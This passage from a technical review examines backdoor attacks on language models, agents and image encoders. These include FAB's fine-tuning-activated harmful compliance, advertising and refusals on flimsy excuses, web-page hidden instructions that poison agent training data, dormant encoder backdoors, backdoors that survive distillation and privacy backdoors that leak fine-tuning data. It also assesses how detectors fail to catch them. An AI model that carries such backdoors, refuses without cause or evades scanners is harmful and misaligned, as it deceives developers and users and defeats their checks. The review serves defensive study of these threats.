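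Reinforcement learning did no better at removing the backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues took a more lightly poisoned τ-Bench agent and rewarded it for completing 200 clean retail tasks. After three passes, its task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack success rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared in these tasks, so the agent never lost reward for responding to it.

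Watch the Weights, the defence in the table, compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. It finds the main directions in which the weights changed, records how strongly normal tasks activate those directions, and flags any task outside the normal range. It caught every triggered task on both benchmarks, but it also flagged nearly every harmless one. At a false alarm rate of 97%, an alarm multiplies the odds that a task is malicious by only 1 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.03.

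The method failed mainly because of the examples that defined "normal". For τ-Bench these were mostly general tool calls, so genuine airline tasks looked abnormal. Better examples might make the method work, but Boisvert's team had already drawn them from the developer's own clean training data, as a sensible developer probably would have.

The same study also weakens the premise that the developer's data are clean. Many developers now collect training data by sending a strong agent onto the web and recording what it does. The researchers placed hidden instructions in some of the pages that such an agent visited, and the agent's mistakes became part of the training set. A model trained on those records leaked data in 91.65% of WebArena tasks that contained the same instructions, compared with 41% for a model without this training. The best of four filters tested on the web records caught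 69.3% of the 1,242 poisoned ones and flagged no harmless ones, which left about 31% of the poisoned records in the set. A scan could therefore correctly pass the released model, and a model fine-tuned from it on such records could still leak data.

### Behaviours that fine-tuning switches on

FAB (finetuning-activated adversarial behaviours), an attack by Gloaguen and colleagues, aims to leave the released model without the planted behaviour, so a scanner may have no active backdoor to find.

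Ordinary training measures how a model behaves with its current weights. In FAB, the provider also estimates how the model will behave after somebody else has trained it. The provider simulates a short fine-tuning run, checks what the resulting copy does, and adjusts the original weights to serve two aims at once:

provider's loss = departure from normal behaviour before fine-tuning + absence of the planted behaviour after simulated fine-tuning

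The first term rewards the released model for behaving like a harmless one, which is also what a behavioural test checks for. The second rewards weights from which a typical fine-tuning run leads to the planted behaviour. That behaviour can then appear when a developer fine-tunes the released model.

Gloaguen's team planted three behaviours: inserting a brand name into answers to ordinary questions, complying with harmful requests, and refusing ordinary requests with flimsy excuses. The table gives the percentage of answers that showed each behaviour, with the figure for an untampered model in brackets.

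| Behaviour and model | Before | After general instructions | After programming | After mathematics | After medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising, Llama 1B | 0.3 (0.0) | 0.1 (0.1) | 11.3 (0.0) | 27.5 (0.0) | 48.3 (0.0) |
| Advertising, Phi-2 | 0.3 (0.0) | 0.6 (0.0) | 47.2 (0.0) | 65.3 (0.0) | 43.8 (0.0) |
| Harmful compliance, Llama 1B | 14.2 (13.9) | 51.5 (10.6) | 82.8 (32.6) | 93.0 (19.8) | 73.6 (8.8) |
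| Harmful compliance, Llama 3B | 3.1 (4.4) | 55.5 (11.0) | 89.9 (42.7) | 94.7 (24.2) | 92.1 (22.5) |
| Refusing, Llama 1B | 1.8 (2.8) | 2.0 (4.0) | 0.7 (0.4) | 25.2 (3.1) | not reported |
| Refusing, Phi-2 | 4.6 (2.6) | 6.0 (5.6) | 8.7 (0.5) | 21.7 (6.3) | not reported |

Before fine-tuning, the tampered 3B model complied with slightly fewer harmful requests than the genuine one, so a hub that tested both would have had no reason to prefer the genuine model. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the tampered model complied with 94.7% of harmful requests and the genuine one with 24.2%.

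The other two behaviours were less dependable. Training on general instructions produced almost no advertising and no extra refusals. Gloaguen and colleagues explain that such data train the model to give plain, helpful answers, which conflicts with both behaviours. Overlap in training data may also have weakened the attack. The provider's simulation used a similar set of general instructions, and when the team tried other sets in the simulation, the attack was always weakest on developers who trained on that same set. But harmful compliance did appear after training on general instructions, at 55.5% in the 3B model, so overlap cannot be the whole reason, and conflict with the developer's task seems to matter more.

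A provider may also be able to achieve higher refusal rates than the table shows. In a separate experiment with Phi-2, the team changed the balance between the provider's two aims. The refusal rate, averaged over five tampered models, rose from 5.0% before mathematics training to 83.4% after it.

Fine-tuning can also activate a conventional backdoor. One version of the 1B model was designed to mention the brand name only if it had been fine-tuned and the prompt contained a particular keyword. Before fine-tuning, the brand name appeared in 0.1% of answers to prompts with the keyword. After fine-tuning, it appeared in 40% to 68% of them, depending on the dataset. It appeared in at most 0.4% of answers to prompts without the keyword, so a developer testing the fine-tuned model on ordinary questions would rarely have seen it.

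### Costs and limits of the attack

The tampering reduced the models' ordinary performance. The 3B model built for harmful compliance scored 42.7% on HumanEval and 56.4% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 56.7% and 68.5% for the genuine model. The advertising models lost about 7 to 10 points on a test of science questions. Anyone who compared a suspicious copy of a famous model with the original could notice differences this large.

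That comparison is harder when the provider releases a new model under its own name. Gloaguen's team made a tampered 3B model that specialised in Galician, a language in which small models usually do badly. It scored 0.48 on a Galician benchmark, against 0.42 for the team's ordinary model, so a developer looking for a Galician model would have had a good reason to choose it. After it was trained on medical questions, 92.3% of its answers contained advertising.

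None of the tampered models had more than about 3 billion parameters. Because of the simulated runs, the attack takes more computing power than normal training, and Gloaguen and colleagues had too little to try larger models. A well-funded provider would be less limited by computing power, but the rates above may not hold for a model twenty times the size.

Gloaguen and colleagues call FAB "remarkably robust" to the developer's choices. They tested this on the 1B advertising model by changing one aspect of the developer's training at a time. The table shows the percentage of answers that contain the brand name, averaged over five runs.

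| Change to the developer's training | Medical questions | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 43.6 | 12.7 | 26.1 |
| Five times as many steps | 31.1 | 10.9 | 8.2 |
| LoRA | 8.8 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| Learning rate doubled | 0.6 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Learning rate cut to a fifth | 4.8 | 0.3 | 4.0 |
| Learning rate cut to a tenth | 3.2 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| Adafactor optimizer | 2.5 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
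| SGD optimizer | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Gradual start, then cosine decay | 17.4 | 1.1 | 11.7 |
| Gradual start, then linear decay | 18.8 | 1.0 | 13.7 |

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and the optimizer is the rule for computing those steps. LoRA, which trains a small adapter instead of the full weights, is a very common way to fine-tune language models.

The rate of the behaviour exceeded 10% in only six of the 27 combinations of nine changes and three datasets, so "robust" is too strong a word for these results. LoRA cut the rate from 43.6% to 8.8% on medical questions and to nearly zero on programming. Doubling the learning rate almost removed the behaviour. However, the behaviour largely persisted when the developer trained for longer, so extra training cannot be relied on to remove it.

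The table does support a weaker claim, since the rate was above 2% in 16 of the 27 combinations and an untampered model almost never produced the brand name. An advertiser might be satisfied with a mention in one of every thirty answers. Gloaguen's team also argue that an attack on a public hub can succeed even if only some of the developers who download the model train it in a way that activates the backdoor. For a single developer, however, the risk depends a lot on settings that few people choose with security in mind.

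The team didn't run the same test on harmful compliance. That behavior might be more robust, because ordinary fine-tuning already pushes models toward it, but this is a guess. They did test the advertising model with other kinds of training. After preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, it mentioned the brand in 12.0% of its answers. When the developer trained the tampered model to imitate a clean one, the rate was between 6.7% and 17.0%.

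Gloaguen and colleagues tested how their models behaved before fine-tuning and how they scored on benchmarks, but don't report running a backdoor scanner on them. Microsoft's scanner seems poorly suited to the FAB models because it tries to reconstruct a trigger, and most of these models have no trigger in their inputs. Another method might find a trace in the weights. Experiments on images provide better direct evidence about scanners and dormant behaviours.

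### Dormant backdoors in image encoders

An image encoder is a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers describing its contents. Developers download one, add a small classifier on top, and train the result on their own images.

The idea of leaving a backdoor unfinished in such a network dates back to at least 2019, when Yao and colleagues planted incomplete backdoors in a released model (*Latent Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*). If a developer then trained the model on a task that included the attacker's chosen class, that training completed the backdoor. Tests on traffic signs, irises and politicians' faces showed that this could work, but the attack assumed that the developer would leave the early layers unchanged. When the developer retrained every layer, the attack's ASR fell from 99% to 0%. In 2022 Ning and colleagues published the Hibernated Backdoor, which is meant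 to make normal training on clean images also push the weights toward the backdoor.

In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) tried to build a dormant backdoor that survives retraining of the whole network. The provider plants a backdoor and then trains the encoder to stop reacting to the trigger, but the developer's fine-tuning brings the reaction back.

They fine-tuned encoders trained on everyday objects to read house numbers, to classify aerial photographs into 45 kinds of scene, or to look for tumours in microscope images of lymph nodes. In the tumour task, the attacker's target class was "no tumour", so a successful attack could delay a patient's treatment. The table shows the ASR of their method before and after fine-tuning, and the ASR of a version of FAB and of the Hibernated Backdoor after fine-tuning.

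| New task | Encoder | Poison-then-Hide, before | Poison-then-Hide, after | FAB, after | Hibernated, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | ResNet-18 | 7.2% | 54.1% | 52.3% | 53.8% |
| Aerial scenes | ResNet-50 | 0.01% | 87.1% | 22.4% | 12.3% |
| Aerial scenes | CLIP | 6.1% | 60.4% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Tumours | ResNet-50 | 57.6% | 97.8% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Tumours | CLIP | 12.9% | 73.3% | 59.9% | 53.1% |

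The headline ASR of about 97% comes from the ResNet-50 tumour task and is the least impressive result in the table. The two older methods did just as well on that task. It has only two classes, and this ASR counts images that already belonged to the attacker's class. The 2019 method scored 50.7% on the same task, about what a trigger with no effect would score if half the images were free of tumours.

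Jin and colleagues therefore also report a stricter measure:

flip rate = images from other classes that the trigger moves into the attacker's class ÷ all images from other classes

The flip rate counts an image as a success only if the model puts it in the attacker's class with the trigger but not without it. For the ResNet-50 tumour classifier, tested on images from a hospital it had not trained on, the ordinary attack success rate (ASR) was 91.9% and the flip rate was 71.8%. The attack still worked on most tumour images, but the ordinary ASR overstated its effect.

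The aerial photographs are better evidence than the house numbers. They have 45 classes, so a model would rarely answer "parking lot" if the trigger did nothing. Poison-then-Hide also beat every older method by a wide margin on the photographs, whereas the three methods in the table were practically tied on house numbers.

Jin and colleagues had to adapt FAB from language models to images, and their version was hardly dormant before fine-tuning. Its ASR on aerial scenes was already above 97%, whereas the tampered language models advertised in 0.3% of answers. FAB's poor results in the comparison show that this adaptation failed, but they are much weaker evidence about FAB in language models.

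The "before" column also shows little about the trigger, because the released ResNet-50 encoder misclassified almost every aerial photograph even without it. The encoder classified 92.2% of these photographs correctly after the provider planted the backdoor, but only 2.1% after the training that hid the backdoor, roughly what random guessing among 45 classes would achieve. The provider released the encoder after this second step, so a hub would have learned little about the trigger by testing it on aerial photographs.

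### Whether the provider must guess the task

To use Jin and colleagues' backdoor, the provider has to anticipate the developer's task and collect some relevant images. Jin and colleagues don't claim that the backdoor works on every task.

The provider's guess about the developer's data need not be exact. In one experiment, the provider prepared the ResNet-50 encoder with one collection of aerial photographs, and the developer trained on another with different scenery and brighter pictures. The flip rate was still 87.5%. The backdoor also survived training on a large amount of clean data. In an experiment on images of house numbers, the developer had about 200 times as many images as the provider, and the ASR was still 55.3%.

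The attack failed when the developer's images looked very different from the provider's. The provider prepared an encoder for photographs of house numbers, and the developer trained it on handwritten digits. The ten classes were the same, and the resulting classifier was 99.4% accurate. Its flip rate was 0.04%, compared with 45.2% when the developer trained on house numbers. The backdoor also disappeared when the developer's data included all of the images that the provider had poisoned, with their correct labels, but a developer has no way to arrange this.

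Jin's team offer a partial mathematical account of why the guess matters. Suppose the provider's simulated run and the developer's real run both use plain gradient descent with learning rate η for T steps. Then

distance between the final weights ≤ (1 + ηK)ᵀ × d + (ρ ÷ K) × [(1 + ηK)ᵀ − 1]

Here d is the distance between the starting weights, and ρ is the largest difference between the gradients that the two datasets produce. K limits how quickly the gradient can change as the weights move. In the simulation, the attacker's class scores higher than the others by some margin when the trigger is present. If the developer's model ends with weights close enough to the simulated ones, relative to that margin, the backdoor must also work there. House numbers and handwritten digits would probably produce very different gradients, so ρ would be large and the guarantee would fail.

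The bound grows too quickly to be of much practical use. If ηK is 0.01, the factor (1 + ηK)ᵀ is about 7 after 200 steps and over 400 million after 2,000. A longer run could in theory end up almost anywhere, so whether the backdoor survives it has to be tested by experiment. The researchers add that their analysis doesn't explain what reactivates the backdoor. They found that encoders that had learned the developer's kind of task better during poisoning tended to have stronger backdoors afterwards. They suggest that the backdoor in these encoders shares features with the real task, and that fine-tuning preserves both.

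Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dormant Backdoor*, claim that an attacker no longer needs to guess how a model will be fine-tuned. Their attack also simulates fine-tuning, on substitute data, but it is meant to exploit features common to all gradient-based training. They report that the poisoned model stays close to a clean one and can evade existing detectors, and that its backdoor activates reliably across diverse datasets and fine-tuning methods.

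If this holds up, it matters a great deal for hubs, because a provider could upload a backdoored general-purpose encoder without having to guess the task and aim at particular users, such as hospitals that analyse tissue samples. But the method in Poison-then-Hide survived several other changes and still failed when the data changed from photographs to handwriting, which is a reason for caution. A convincing test of the new claim would use a similarly large change and retrain every layer.

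FAB did not need access to the distribution of the developer's data, although Li and colleagues also describe earlier attacks of this kind as assuming it. The provider simulated training on general instructions, and the planted behaviours appeared after training on mathematics and medicine. Simulating the developer's actual dataset made the attack less effective. Whether an attack needs such data may depend on the attacker's goal. An encoder backdoor targets one class in the developer's task, such as "parking lot", while a chat model can insert a brand name or comply with a harmful request whatever subject the developer trained it on.

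### Seven defences against a dormant backdoor

Jin and colleagues tried seven published defences on their models, mostly on ResNet-50 encoders for aerial scenes. Some are meant to detect a backdoor, and others are meant to remove one or block suspicious inputs.

| Defence | Approach | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | looks for an unusually small patch that forces one class | flagged none of 5 released encoders and 1 of 5 fine-tuned models, but with the wrong class |
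| DECREE | reconstructs a compact trigger from the encoder | flagged none of the 10 |
| Fine-Pruning | removes neurons that clean images barely use | cut the fine-tuned model's ASR from 87% to 20% but its accuracy from 93% to 62%; more training brought the ASR back to 48% |
| MIMIC | trains a replacement with the help of a reference encoder | cut the ASR below 4%; more training brought it back to between 7% and 47% |
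| MARTINI | reconstructs triggers and retrains the model to resist them | ASR of 81.5% after further training |
| DeDe | rejects suspicious inputs | rejected 79% to 89% of clean inputs |
| CLIP-Inspector | reconstructs triggers in CLIP models | flagged 5 of 5 CLIP models and cut the ASR to 2.2% |

MIMIC achieved its strongest results with a truly clean reference encoder, but a developer who had one could use it instead of the suspicious model.

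CLIP-Inspector is the only clear success. It nearly eliminated the backdoor while keeping accuracy at 95.1%, which shows that the backdoor leaves a trace that a suitable tool can find. That accuracy matches the CLIP models after fine-tuning, when the backdoor was active, whereas the released CLIP encoders classified only about 2% of aerial photographs correctly. The result therefore supports scanning the derived model, but it doesn't establish that a hub could have caught the encoder before anyone fine-tuned it. Jin and colleagues also don't report CLIP-Inspector's false alarm rate on clean CLIP models.

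The line for Neural Cleanse is the most relevant to the value of a hub's scan. Neural Cleanse flagged none of the five released encoders that had a dormant backdoor, and none of ten clean ones. At those rates, a pass leaves the odds of a dormant backdoor unchanged, as in the earlier calculation. But five models are very few, and a detector that normally caught 45% of such encoders would still miss all five about one time in twenty.

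Other researchers found similar results with BadBone, another backdoor that stays hidden until a developer adapts the model. According to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, Neural Cleanse and another detector, ABS, rated all six poisoned models clean, but a third, MNTD, flagged at least one. The provider again had to anticipate how developers would use the model.

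Across the two studies, Neural Cleanse scanned 11 models with dormant backdoors and detected none. If both attacks were equally hard to find, a detector with a true detection rate of 24% would miss all 11 only about 5% of the time. This figure is rough because the attacks differ. Neural Cleanse also looks for small patches, and the backdoor in Poison-then-Hide does not depend on them. Its failures are good evidence that passing this scan does little to rule out a dormant backdoor, but weaker evidence about scanners in general.

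Scanning a model after fine-tuning does not guarantee that it is safe either. Neural Cleanse and DECREE found nothing useful in the fine-tuned ResNet-50 models, even though the trigger worked on 87% of images. Testing the fine-tuned weights avoids scanning too early, but the scanner must still be able to recognise the backdoor.

The effect of LoRA also differs between the experiments, so a developer can't count on it for protection. It sharply weakened FAB's advertising. But in the one LoRA run by Jin's team, on house numbers, training only 2.5% of the weights gave an attack success rate of 55.0%, about the same as full fine-tuning.

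### Leaking the developer's own data

The attacks described so far all change how the derived model behaves for its users. A provider may instead want the developer's training data, which can include confidential documents or questions from real customers.

Feng and Tramèr showed in *Privacy Backdoors* (2024) that a provider can tamper with a model's weights so that someone can later reconstruct individual fine-tuning examples. Zhang, Sun and colleagues argue in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (2026) that this method needs more access than a deployed chatbot would normally give. In their experiments, the provider could only send messages to the fine-tuned model and read its replies.

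The researchers prepared four Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on two datasets of 5,000 question-answer pairs each. Under realistic conditions, the provider recovered up to 76.3% of the developer's questions word for word, or about 3,800. With more advance knowledge of the data, the provider recovered up to 94.9%. Answers are often easy to reproduce from the questions, so the developer effectively loses most of the dataset. Larger models tended to leak more.

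Language models memorise some of their training data even without this preparation, so a prepared model needs to be compared with an unprepared one. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, the same request recovered 9.1% of the questions from an unprepared model and 39.6% from a prepared one. The preparation didn't hurt the released model's general performance. Its score on a broad knowledge test stayed at 71.3%, and its score for following instructions rose slightly.

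A hub would struggle to find this backdoor by looking for harmful outputs. It scans the model before the model is trained on the developer's data, so the model has nothing confidential to reveal. However, the provider's secret request already makes the released model repeat questions from the provider's own training data, so a scanner could in principle detect the backdoor if it could work out the request.

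Zhang and colleagues asked the fine-tuned model in plain words for its training questions. One prepared version revealed 26.7% of them, compared with 4.6% for a normal model, which could reasonably have made a developer suspicious. Another prepared version revealed only 6.2%. Training for longer made the leak worse. Differential privacy, which limits how much a model can learn from any single example, reduced the leak but often made the model considerably less useful.

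The leak depends on whether the developer computes the loss, which measures the model's errors, on both the questions and the answers or on the answers alone. If the questions are included, the model learns to reproduce them, and the provider can then use the backdoor to extract what it has memorised. Zhang and colleagues found that several popular tools included the questions by default, among them version 0.15.1 of TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models. Most chatbots only need to produce answers, so many developers who accepted that default would have gained little from it.

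## Experiments on distilled and quantized models

Distillation looks safer than fine-tuning because the student doesn't inherit the teacher's weights. A fine-tuned model starts from the provider's weights and keeps any that training doesn't change. A student learns only from the teacher's responses to the developer's examples. If those examples are clean, the training data contains neither the trigger nor the teacher's response to it, so the student has no obvious way to learn the backdoor.

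The weak point in this argument is how much information the teacher's responses contain. In response-based distillation, the student learns to copy the probability that the teacher gives to every class, including the wrong ones. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how visible the small probabilities are. If the teacher gives class i the score zᵢ, then

probability of class i = exp(zᵢ ÷ τ) ÷ sum of exp(zⱼ ÷ τ) over all classes j

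Suppose a teacher sees an ordinary stop sign and produces these scores:

| Class | Score | Probability at τ = 1 | Probability at τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 8 | 99.2% | 61.9% |
| Speed limit | 3 | 0.7% | 22.8% |
| Yield | 1 | 0.1% | 15.3% |

At temperature τ = 1, the student learns little except that the image shows a stop sign. At τ = 5, it also learns that the teacher gives "speed limit" a higher score than "yield". Developers raise the temperature because these relative scores help a small student learn. But if a backdoor slightly raises the teacher's score for "speed limit" on clean images, the student also learns to score it higher.

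Two other kinds of distillation also give the student more than the teacher's final answers. Feature-based distillation copies the teacher's internal features, and relation-based distillation copies how similarly the teacher represents different examples.

### Active backdoors in image classifiers

In 2021, Ge and colleagues published an early attack designed to survive distillation. The attacker trains the teacher alongside a simulated student, and adjusts the trigger and the teacher until the student has the backdoor too.

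Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, rebuilt this attack and also tested its trigger on models that nobody had tampered with. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, an untampered teacher put 94.4% of the triggered images in the attacker's class, and three students trained from it by response-based distillation put 95% to 96% there. The attack therefore hardly needed a backdoor, because the trigger worked as a universal adversarial perturbation, a pattern that misleads an untampered model on most images.

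On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, the trigger had almost no effect on untampered models. Planting the backdoor cut the teacher's accuracy from 74.1% to 27.3%, so few developers would download it. However, Wang and Zhao limited the strength of the trigger more tightly than Ge and colleagues did, which may explain much of the loss of accuracy.

Their own attack, BackWeak, uses a trigger that barely affects untampered models and needs no simulated student. The teacher's ASR was above 99.9% on both datasets. Under response-based distillation, the three students' ASRs were 93.1% to 99.2% on CIFAR-10 and 69.7% to 81.4% on the ImageNet subset. The same trigger had an ASR of only 2% to 4% on students of an untampered teacher, so in this case the backdoor itself had transferred. The developer also used different images from the provider, although both sets came from the same collection.

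Whether the backdoor transferred depended on how gradually the provider had trained it into the teacher:

| Size of the provider's training steps | Teacher's ASR | Student's ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 100% | 3.6% |
| Medium | 100% | 33.5% |
| Small | 99.9% | 97.4% |

The three teachers respond to the trigger almost identically, so testing only the teachers would not show which backdoor would reach a student. Wang and Zhao suggest that large steps make the teacher learn the trigger as a separate rule that has no effect on clean images, while small steps blend the backdoor into the features the teacher uses for its ordinary task. They suggest that this blending shifts the teacher's outputs on clean images slightly toward the attacker's class, and that the student learns to reproduce the shift.

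The effects of the developer's settings fit this explanation. The student's ASR was 21.1% at τ = 1 and 97.4% at τ = 5, where small probabilities count for more. It was 18.5% when the imitation loss had a weight of 0.1 and 97.4% when the weight was 0.5. The student's accuracy changed by less than a percentage point in either comparison, so a developer choosing settings by accuracy alone would have had little reason to avoid the dangerous ones.

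BackWeak was also easy to remove. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on clean images, then trains the suspect model to match the copy's internal attention. When Wang and Zhao applied it to the teacher before distillation, the student's ASR fell from 97.5% to 3.3%, about the level of a clean student. Accuracy also fell, from 88.0% to 70.7% for the teacher and from 89.8% to 85.7% for the student.

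### Active backdoors in language models

Most older backdoors in language models do not survive distillation. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) tested six backdoored Llama 2 models from earlier research. Each backdoor was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They distilled each model into a clean Llama 2 model on Alpaca, a public set of general instructions. With the trigger, the teachers complied with 10.3% to 93.3% of harmful requests, but no student complied with more than 5.7%. The trigger raised a student's rate by at most three percentage points.

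Five of the six teachers had an attack success rate (ASR) below 37%, so their backdoors were already weak before distillation. The sixth is better evidence of distillation's effect, because its ASR fell from 93.3% in the teacher to 2.0% in the student.

De Muri and colleagues attribute the failures to the choice of trigger. Attackers usually pick rare words so that nobody sets off the backdoor by accident. Those words appeared in about 1% of the Alpaca instructions or in none, so the student's training data contained almost no examples of the teacher's responses to them.

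The researchers then built a backdoor whose trigger combines several ordinary words. Each word is common in the developer's data, but they rarely appear together. One word alone doesn't set off the behaviour, but it shifts the teacher's probabilities slightly toward that behaviour, and the student learns from many such shifts. To check this, the researchers removed every instruction that contained any of the trigger words. As they gradually put the instructions back, the backdoor transferred more strongly.

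The experiments tested two planted behaviours: complying with harmful requests and answering in French. The table gives the share of the student's answers that showed each behaviour.

| Teacher and student | Harmful, with trigger | Harmful, without | French, with trigger | French, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | 63.3% | 45.3% | 49.7% | 1.7% |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | 25.3% | 5.1% | 62.8% | 1.9% |
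| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | 20.7% | 21.1% | 68.6% | 3.3% |

The student models almost never answered in French without the trigger but did so about half the time or more with it, even when the student and teacher came from different companies.

The evidence from harmful requests is weaker. The Mistral student complied equally often with and without the trigger, so its 20.7% compliance rate is not evidence of a backdoor. The Qwen student had lost much of its ability to refuse, and the trigger raised its compliance rate by only 18 percentage points. Both students were unsafe, but an ordinary test with harmful requests would have shown this. Distillation can also weaken safeguards without an attacker. Students of an untampered Llama 3 teacher complied with about 10% of harmful requests, and with about 20% when they were distilled on mathematics problems.

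The provider needs some idea of which data the developer will use. When De Muri and colleagues prepared a Llama 3 teacher for Alpaca, the student's ASR for harmful requests was 23.9% after distillation on Alpaca, but only 7.8% on a collection of chatbot conversations and 8.9% on programming exercises. Preparing the teacher for all three datasets lowered the Alpaca rate to 16.9% but raised the other two to 59.9% and 36.9%. A provider could plausibly prepare a teacher for the datasets developers will use, because many developers use the same few public ones.

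The teachers in these experiments had active backdoors, with ASRs of 82.9% to 98.4% in the models used for the table. A good enough scanner could therefore detect them. De Muri and colleagues did not test any defences, so their results don't show whether existing scanners would.

### SCAR, a backdoor that is dormant in the teacher

Chen and colleagues tried to build a teacher with no active backdoor to find. Their method, SCAR, trains the teacher toward four goals at once:

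1. The teacher classifies ordinary images correctly.
2. The teacher also classifies images with the trigger correctly.
3. A simulated student, distilled from the teacher on clean images, classifies ordinary images correctly.
4. The simulated student puts images with the trigger in the attacker's class.

The third and fourth goals are difficult because the provider can influence the simulated student only through the teacher. In each round, SCAR distils a new simulated student, estimates how a small change to the teacher would have changed that student, and adjusts the teacher accordingly. The process took about 21 hours on one graphics card for CIFAR-10 and 59 hours for a 50-class subset of ImageNet, so a single attacker could run it.

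The main experiments used a ResNet-50 teacher and three smaller students. The provider did not know which students or which kind of distillation the developer would choose. These are the results for response-based distillation:

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a clean teacher | 94.1% | 70.1% |
| Accuracy of the SCAR teacher | 92.5% | 64.3% |
| ASR of the SCAR teacher | 1.5% | 2.1% |
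| ASR of the MobileNet-V2 student | 99.9% | 81.7% |
| ASR of the ShuffleNet-V2 student | 99.0% | 72.9% |
| ASR of the EfficientViT student | 86.3% | 53.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the teacher gave the attacker's answer for about 1.5% of triggered images, while the MobileNet-V2 student did so for nearly all of them. The other two kinds of distillation gave similar results, with attack success rates of 77.3% to 99.9% on CIFAR-10 and 53.0% to 92.0% on the ImageNet subset.

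The attack was weaker on the ImageNet subset, where it also lowered the teacher's accuracy by almost six percentage points. A developer comparing this teacher with a clean ResNet-50 would probably have chosen the clean model. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger images and more classes make the training less stable. If so, SCAR might not work well on the full 1,000 classes.

The backdoor also worked less often in students distilled on different data. When Chen and colleagues used a dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but a different mix of pictures, the students' ASRs fell to between 54.8% and 75.6%. The teacher's accuracy on these pictures was only 68.8%, so a developer might have abandoned this teacher.

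All of these models are small image classifiers with at most 50 classes, and Chen and colleagues leave language models to future work. Gloaguen's team tested distillation with a tampered language model, but they used the tampered model as the student.

### Whether the teacher causes the student's errors

SCAR's trigger raises the same question as the 2021 attack. Before altering the teacher, the method searches for a pattern that misleads both a clean teacher and a clean student. Chen and colleagues themselves compare the pattern to a universal adversarial perturbation.

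Wang and Zhao argue that the attack succeeds mostly because of the pattern itself. On their account, the provider finds a pattern that fools ordinary classifiers and trains the teacher to resist it. The student learns the teacher's ordinary task from clean images but not its resistance, so the pattern fools the student as it would any other model.

They tested this idea on a simplified version of SCAR that leaves out the simulated student. The table compares triggers of increasing strength on CIFAR-10. Its first column shows how much each trigger raised an untampered teacher's predictions of the attacker's class.

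| Effect on an untampered teacher | ASR of the tampered teacher | ASR of its student |
|---|---|---|
| 14 percentage points | 1.3% | 4.5% |
| 70 percentage points | 1.4% | 32.5% |
| 88 percentage points | 1.5% | 61.2% |
| 90 percentage points | 1.5% | 87.1% |

The attack succeeded only with triggers that already fooled the untampered teacher. When Wang and Zhao used BackWeak's much weaker trigger instead, the student's attack success rate was about 2%.

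This is good evidence about the simplified version, but SCAR also uses a simulated student, and Chen and colleagues measured what that adds. Without the simulation, ASR on CIFAR-10 was 82.9% in MobileNet-V2 and 51.6% and 31.4% in the other two students, compared with 99.9%, 99.0% and 86.3% for the full method. The simulation therefore accounts for a small part of the effect in MobileNet-V2 and a large part in the other two. The special pattern is still essential, since no student's ASR was above 2.1% when the trigger was a plain white patch.

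The best control would be to test SCAR's trigger on students distilled from a clean teacher. Chen and colleagues list an attack success rate of exactly 0% for every clean model, but this is hard to believe if they tested that trigger, because they chose it to mislead clean models. Even without a trigger, a classifier with 60% or 70% accuracy would misclassify a few images as the attacker's class. The zeros probably come from another test or are placeholders.

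What SCAR shows about hub scans depends on whether the pattern fools students of honest teachers as often as students of the tampered one. If it does, the developer's student would be unsafe because of a common weakness in image classifiers. The attacker wouldn't need to upload anything, and no scan of the teacher could prevent the attack. If the tampered teacher makes its students more vulnerable, as the experiment without the simulated student suggests, the provider has planted something that the scan missed. The evidence points to a mixture of the two.

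The results of cleaning the teacher also fit this interpretation. NAD removed BackWeak, but when Chen and colleagues applied it to a SCAR teacher, MobileNet-V2 students distilled from that teacher still had ASRs between 89.2% and 99.9%. Wang and Zhao explain that a method for removing planted behaviour from weights can't remove a weakness that clean models share. Another defence, which cleans each image before the student classifies it, lowered the students' ASRs to between 52.6% and 76.0%, but also lowered their accuracy by about eight percentage points.

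### What detectors found in the SCAR teachers

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, none of the detectors identified the attacker's class. That result is narrower than their conclusion that SCAR can effectively evade detection. A hub can reject a model without knowing which class the attacker chose, and some of the tests gave it a reason to do so.

Two of the detectors, Neural Cleanse and BTI-DBF, scanned three kinds of teacher trained on CIFAR-10. Neural Cleanse flags a class when its anomaly index exceeds 2. BTI-DBF, a newer method, learns to alter images to bring out a possible backdoor, then flags the model if the model assigns more than half of the 10,000 altered images to one class.

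| Teacher | Highest index in Neural Cleanse | Most images in one class in BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.15 (passed) | 7,113 (flagged) |
| VGG-19 | 2.10 (flagged) | 5,610 (flagged) |
| ViT | 1.02 (passed) | 1,130 (passed) |

Neural Cleanse flagged two classes in VGG-19, with indices of 2.01 and 2.10, but neither was the attacker's target class. Chen and colleagues count these as false detections. A hub that rejected every flagged model would still have rejected VGG-19, and if it also ran BTI-DBF, it would have rejected ResNet-50 too. Only the ViT teacher would have passed both scans. Its students had attack success rates of 84.6% to 95.0% under response-based distillation, so this one model shows that a pass does not guarantee a safe student.

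The flags may still not be evidence of SCAR, because Chen and colleagues don't report how often the detectors flag clean versions of these teachers. The two indices for VGG-19 are barely over the threshold, and the earlier bell-curve calculation suggests that about one in five clean ten-class networks would have at least one class over it. The BTI-DBF results are more abnormal, since an even spread would put 1,000 images in each class, but they also need to be compared with results from clean models.

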